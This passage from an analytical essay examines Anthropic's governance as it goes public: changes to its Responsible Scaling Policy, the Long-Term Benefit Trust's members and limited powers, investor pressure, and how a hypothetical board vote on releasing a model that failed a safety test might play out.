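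The second revision, version 3.0 of February 2026, went much further and dropped Anthropic's general promise to stop on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. It separated the measures Anthropic would take whatever its competitors did from those it thought the whole industry should adopt. Anthropic also promised to publish safety goals and regular risk reports. It reasoned that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the less careful ones would set the pace. That argument has some force, but a company could use it to excuse nearly any release as long as it has a competitor.

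Mowshowitz found the same position in the S-1. Anthropic had been promoting a set of proposals called "Pacing the Frontier." In Mowshowitz's reading, it would accept outside evaluators working inside the company but would adopt the other proposals only if the industry adopted them together.

The trust's power to elect directors did not prevent any of this. Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder elected by the trust, was already on the board when Anthropic adopted version 3.0. A director elected by the trust need not prefer a strict policy, and may sincerely think that a promise to stop unilaterally would do more harm than good.

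Breaking Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is not in itself illegal. Anthropic kept the policy as a voluntary one when it published a separate framework in December 2025 to comply with California's SB 53. The state can enforce the framework with penalties, while Anthropic can revise the policy more freely. OpenAI also has one document of each kind.

### Good people or firm rules

Anthropic's approach has an advantage over a detailed certificate because a trustee or director can respond to facts that the drafters never imagined. In 2021 nobody could have written a sensible release test for the models of 2026, and a wrong rule might have been very hard to repeal. The effect of OpenAI's safety-and-security clause, by contrast, depends on how lawyers interpret a few words written in 2025.

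The approach also suits the PBC statute, which leaves directors to weigh the competing interests. The power to choose directors is the most useful one available when the law would allow them to make either a cautious or an incautious decision.

Still, the trustees have few ways to use that power quickly. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that they "cannot determine the everyday decisions of these directors" and might be unable to remove a majority of them in a disagreement. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic's S-1 likewise gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They can give advice and replace directors.

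Mowshowitz complains instead that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety, and its membership supports this. The first five trustees included the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Only one of the five, the global health leader Neil Buddy Shah, was still a trustee at the time of the offering. The other trustees by then were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. The fifth seat was empty. Anthropic (2026) stresses that trustees hold no equity in the company, which makes them more independent than most of its directors. But none of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety, which Anthropic lists first among the kinds of expertise trustees are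 meant to have.

At least one trustee should be able to tell whether engineers are right when they say a test result is harmless, because trustees have to notice a problem before they can act on it. The others may not need that expertise. Bernanke has run an institution through a crisis in which experts disagreed and delay was harmful, and that may be better preparation for choosing directors than a career in machine learning. Filling the fifth seat with a safety researcher would meet much of Mowshowitz's objection with little downside.

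In late October, the members of the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected Narasimhan and, loops infers, Liddell too, which would mean that the trust's directors control the committee. Narasimhan has close to the right experience, because drug companies must prove that a product is safe before selling it, but neither member is an AI specialist.

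Selling shares to the public adds another strain. In June 2026, before the founders' special Class F share was disclosed, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reported a warning from Harvard Law about the coming offering. The Class F share addresses that warning as far as voting is concerned. Anthropic tells Class A buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any stockholder vote.

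Investors have other kinds of influence, though. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the offering to put growing pressure on the company's governance. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor who studies corporate governance, discussed the same tension in November with Frazier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*. A falling share price makes it harder to recruit people who are paid partly in stock, and more expensive to raise money for computing power. Some of the pressure is contractual. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, so a long delay to a profitable model might cost Anthropic money from an investor that has no vote.

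Each founder also loses about $240 million on paper when the share price falls by one dollar, before accounting for their gifts to charity. Under section 365(c), owning that stock does not by itself count as a conflict of interest.

Gadinis thinks publicity may restrain the company as strongly as the trust does, because a listed company has to answer questions that a private one can ignore. Under federal securities law, investors who bought in the offering can also sue over an important falsehood in the registration statement, without holding a 2 percent stake or proving a director's motives. If Anthropic had falsely told them that it tests every model in a certain way, they would have a better case than anyone suing to enforce the public benefit. But they would be suing over their financial losses, and a company can reduce the risk of such suits by promising less.

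Anthropic has more control over what it discloses about its mission. The PBC statute requires a report to stockholders every two years, while Anthropic made its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) public and says it will publish one annually. The report measures progress under five headings, two on AI safety and the others on democracy, prosperity and the sharing of benefits, and includes a closing commentary by the trust. This is more than the law requires, but Anthropic chose the headings. Impressive medical results and a serious safety failure could occur in the same year, and the statute does not specify how to weigh them against each other. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit is expensive.

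After the founders go and the Class F share disappears, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, KSL reports, which would slow down any investor trying to take control. Class A holders would then decide the elections that the founders decide now. The trust would become the strongest single force at the company, and Mowshowitz expects it to be in charge. The trustees' quality matters more for that period than for the present, when four founders who agree can outvote everyone else on most stockholder votes.

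### The release vote at Anthropic

Anthropic's board might never hold the vote imagined earlier, on whether to release a model despite a failed safety test. Under the 2024 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough, and they informed the board and the trust. So the first question for the trustees would be whether they had heard about the failed test in time to act.

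Suppose they had, and the directors voted. The three directors elected by the founders' vote favor release, and the three elected by the trust alone oppose it, so the seventh director decides. If that director sides with the founders, the company releases the model, and the trustees can't remove the director without the consent of a committee that includes a founder. They could remove the three directors whom the trust alone elects, but those three agreed with them.

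If one of the trust's three directors had supplied the fourth vote, the trustees could replace that director with someone more careful, who might persuade the board to withdraw the model. Withdrawal could help if Anthropic sells access through its own servers, where it can switch the model off, but users would already have had it for days or weeks.

A lawsuit against Anthropic's directors would probably fail, because the PBC statute's safe harbor would protect them and Anthropic is not known to have a clause like OpenAI Group's. The directors could even record in the minutes that they weighed lost revenue against public safety and chose revenue, as long as the choice was not irrational. Under OpenAI Group's clause, the same minutes would be evidence of a breach.

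The structure gives a board far more protection when it decides to withhold a model. If the seventh director joined the trust's three in holding the model back, Class A investors could not replace any of the four, and the safe harbor would protect the decision. Amazon and Google could object but would have no vote. The founders could replace only the three directors who had agreed with them. To go further, they would have to persuade Anthropic's employees to help them overrule the trust.
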